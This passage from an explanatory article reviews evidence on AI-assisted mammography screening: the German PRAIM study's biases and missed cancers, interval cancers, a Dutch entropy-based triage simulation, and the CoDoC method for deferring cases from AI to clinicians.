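In the software group, 3,959 examinations scored high enough for an alert. The alert appeared for 2,233 of them, and radiologists accepted it for 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all cancers found in the group. More than a third of these recalls found cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the group. Eisemann and colleagues say the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have flagged some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were for women who had cancer.

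Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, and this choice biased the comparison. Some used Vara's viewer to read the examinations labelled normal, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because Vara's lacked a synchronised zoom for much of the study. This moved suspicious cases into the control group. The researchers had to change their analysis plan and weighted the examinations so that the two groups had a similar mix of radiologists and AI labels.

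| Per 1,000 women | Software group | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found, before weighting | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after weighting | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before weighting | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after weighting | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After weighting, the detection rate was 17.6% higher in the software group (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The claim that recalls did not increase depends on the weighting, because the unweighted recall rate was higher with the software. A placebo analysis, which should have found no effect, gave a difference in detection of 0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias could remain.

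Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, accounted for about 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women. Some of these tumours would never cause harm, so finding more of them can lead to unnecessary treatment. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant.

### Forty-five cancers labelled normal

Radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations that the software labelled normal, or about one in 5,800. A random selection of the same size would have included about 1,630 of the 2,881 cancers in the study. The score therefore ranked the study's cancers very well.

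The software scored the control group's examinations too, which makes it possible to compare how radiologists handled "normal" examinations with and without Vara's viewer.

| Examinations labelled normal | Software group | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

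If radiologists had found cancers in the software group at the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 instead of 20. One possible reason is that the label made them less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled normal and 30 seconds on those with no label, though clear images may be quicker to read anyway. But they sent just as many of these cases to a consensus conference, which suggests they weren't simply inattentive. Radiologists who noticed something odd may also have switched viewers before submitting the report, which could have moved some cancers to the control group. Chance could also explain much of the gap, because there were so few cancers.

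Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would happen if nobody read the examinations labelled normal. The programme's reading work would fall by 56.7%, and the software group's detection rate would still be 16.7% higher than the control group's. The calculation excludes the 20 cancers that radiologists found in the software group despite the label. If the label had also caused radiologists to overlook other cancers, leaving these examinations unread would miss more than those 20.

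### Cancers between screening rounds

The 45 cancers include only the confident misses that a radiologist caught. If both radiologists agree with a wrong "normal" label, the woman gets no biopsy and is recorded as healthy. The error is discovered only if she is diagnosed later, often after she notices a lump. A cancer diagnosed between a negative screening and the next one is called an interval cancer.

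Counting these cancers takes years. *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* (2026) looked at 260 interval cancers in the UK, where women are screened every three years. It found that 20% appeared in the first year after screening, 30% in the second and 50% in the third. Many evaluations don't wait that long. In the review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), two of the six studies that reported error rates counted only cancers found at screening, and the other four followed women for 12 or 24 months.

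Two small studies checked how AI had scored the earlier, negative mammograms of women with interval cancers:

- *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) covered 18 cancers in women with previous breast surgery or biopsy clips. The AI gave 8 a low score, 9 an intermediate score and 1 an elevated score, and it marked the right place in only 3.
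- *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026) covered 46 cancers. The AI marked the right place in 16 and the wrong place in 11, which leaves 19 that presumably had low scores.

Not all of these were mistakes in reading the image, because some tumours are invisible or haven't yet formed at the time of screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found no visible signs of cancer in 82 (69%). Screening can't catch those cancers at any threshold, but a woman told that her result is normal may still be falsely reassured.

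The best evidence on whether AI changes the number of interval cancers comes from MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial of 105,934 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which was its aim, but didn't establish a decrease. Sensitivity was higher with AI (80.5% against 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

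MASAI used a different workflow from the German sites. The AI's score determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination, so a radiologist read every one. The interval cancer rate therefore measures the misses of radiologists and AI together, and doesn't show how many of the women with interval cancers had low scores.

By a rough calculation, PRAIM's count of 45 confident misses could leave out about 325 more, seven times the number found at screening. This assumes that the 461,818 German women would have about 810 interval cancers, which is MASAI's rate without AI, and that the software labelled 40% of those cases normal, roughly the share with low scores in the two small studies. The true figure could be very different, because the studies used other software, other cutoffs and other groups of women. Most of these tumours might also have been invisible. Eisemann and colleagues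 planned to follow the women for two to three years, which would provide an actual count.

### A Dutch test that does use entropy

Dutch researchers tested a similar approach with entropy as the score. According to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), they used half of 41,469 past examinations from Utrecht to choose thresholds and the other half to test them. The AI estimated the probability of cancer in the most suspicious region and decided alone if the entropy of that estimate was low enough. This happened in 38% of examinations, and two radiologists read the rest. In this simulation, recall and detection rates were almost the same as with double reading.

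The AI separated women with and without cancer better when it was certain (AUC 0.96) than when it was uncertain (0.87). It would have confidently missed only one cancer found at screening, an early tumour in a 52-year-old woman (RSNA).

That single case understates the number of confident misses. At the reported rate of 9.8 cancers per 1,000, the examinations where the AI was certain included about 77 cancers. Its sensitivity was 85.4%, so it missed about 11 of them. The ten or so besides that single case were presumably interval cancers, which radiologists had also missed. This is roughly consistent with double reading's sensitivity of 88.9%, or about nine misses.

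### Learning when to defer

The developers of the German software chose its cutoffs to label a certain share of examinations. Another approach is to estimate from past cases the scores at which the AI is right more often than a clinician, and let the AI decide only at those scores. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, introduced a system of this kind called CoDoC. For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient had the disease. It doesn't need the images or access to the AI's inner workings.

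A weight λ between 0 and 1 sets the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. Suppose λ applies to sensitivity and 1 − λ to specificity. When the AI's answer at score z is "no disease", deferring to the clinician is worthwhile if

λ × P(z, clinician says yes | ill) > (1 − λ) × P(z, clinician says yes | well)

The left side is the benefit from ill patients the clinician would catch, and the right side is the harm from false alarms. A matching rule applies when the AI answers "disease".

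For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 women have cancer and λ is 0.5. The AI gives 500 women middling scores just below its cutoff, and 20 of them have cancer. A radiologist would find 12 of the 20 cancers and wrongly recall 40 healthy women. Deferring these cases to the radiologist would raise sensitivity by 12 percentage points and lower specificity by 0.4 points, so CoDoC defers them. Another 6,000 women have very low scores, and one of them has cancer. A radiologist would find that cancer but wrongly recall 180 healthy women. Deferring these cases would raise sensitivity by 1 point and lower specificity by 1.8 points, so CoDoC keeps the AI's result and the cancer is missed.

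When the tuning data contain few past cancers, many different cutoffs fit equally well. CoDoC reduces this problem by smoothing, which spreads each case over nearby scores so that a single patient can't move a cutoff far. Smoothing helped on a US dataset with only 26 cancers for tuning, but on large datasets, searching for the best cutoffs without it worked about as well.

The table compares three of the tests. Each cell gives sensitivity, then specificity.

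| Test | Clinicians | AI alone | CoDoC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK mammograms, two readers | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 68.3%, 96.9% |
| US mammograms, one reader | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% | 96.7%, 90.9% |
| Tuberculosis X-rays, third of five AI products | 89.4%, 62.4% | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% |

In the UK test, CoDoC also reduced readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives than with double reading, although the specificities in the table imply about 21%.

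Different follow-up periods probably explain much of the large difference in sensitivity between the UK and US mammograms. The UK test counted every cancer confirmed within 39 months, including interval cancers, while the US test counted only those confirmed within 120 days. The US figures would therefore leave out most cancers that both the radiologist and the AI missed.

Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, state that the work used only historic data and did not take place in a real clinic. The simulations reuse radiologists' past opinions, so they can't capture a change in behaviour like the one in the respiratory failure study.

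### When no deferral rule helps

CoDoC improved three of five commercial AI products for tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, but not the two most accurate ones. To find out why, the researchers let it defer cases in up to ten separate score ranges and fitted those ranges directly to the test cases, which a normal evaluation wouldn't allow. Even then, CoDoC barely improved on the two products alone, so more data or a cleverer rule based on the same score wouldn't have helped much.

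Radiologists may still have been right about some patients whom these two products got wrong. But no rule based on the score can identify these patients if the AI is more accurate than radiologists for most others with the same scores. For example, if a model that relies on chest drains to detect effusions gives patients with an untreated effusion the same very low scores as many healthy people, CoDoC may well accept the AI's result for all of them.

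The score can carry useful information about a group without identifying it. On the UK mammograms, the AI had lower specificity than radiologists for women over 70. CoDoC deferred more of these women's cases without knowing their ages and recovered much of the lost specificity, but still didn't outperform the radiologists.

CoDoC also has to be retuned for a new patient population. When the researchers applied a mammography AI to an unfamiliar US population, its accuracy fell. After they tuned CoDoC on local cases, the combination outperformed both the AI and the radiologists. They report a benefit with as few as 40 local cases. Those cases need known outcomes, so a screening programme has to wait for interval cancers to appear before it can include them.
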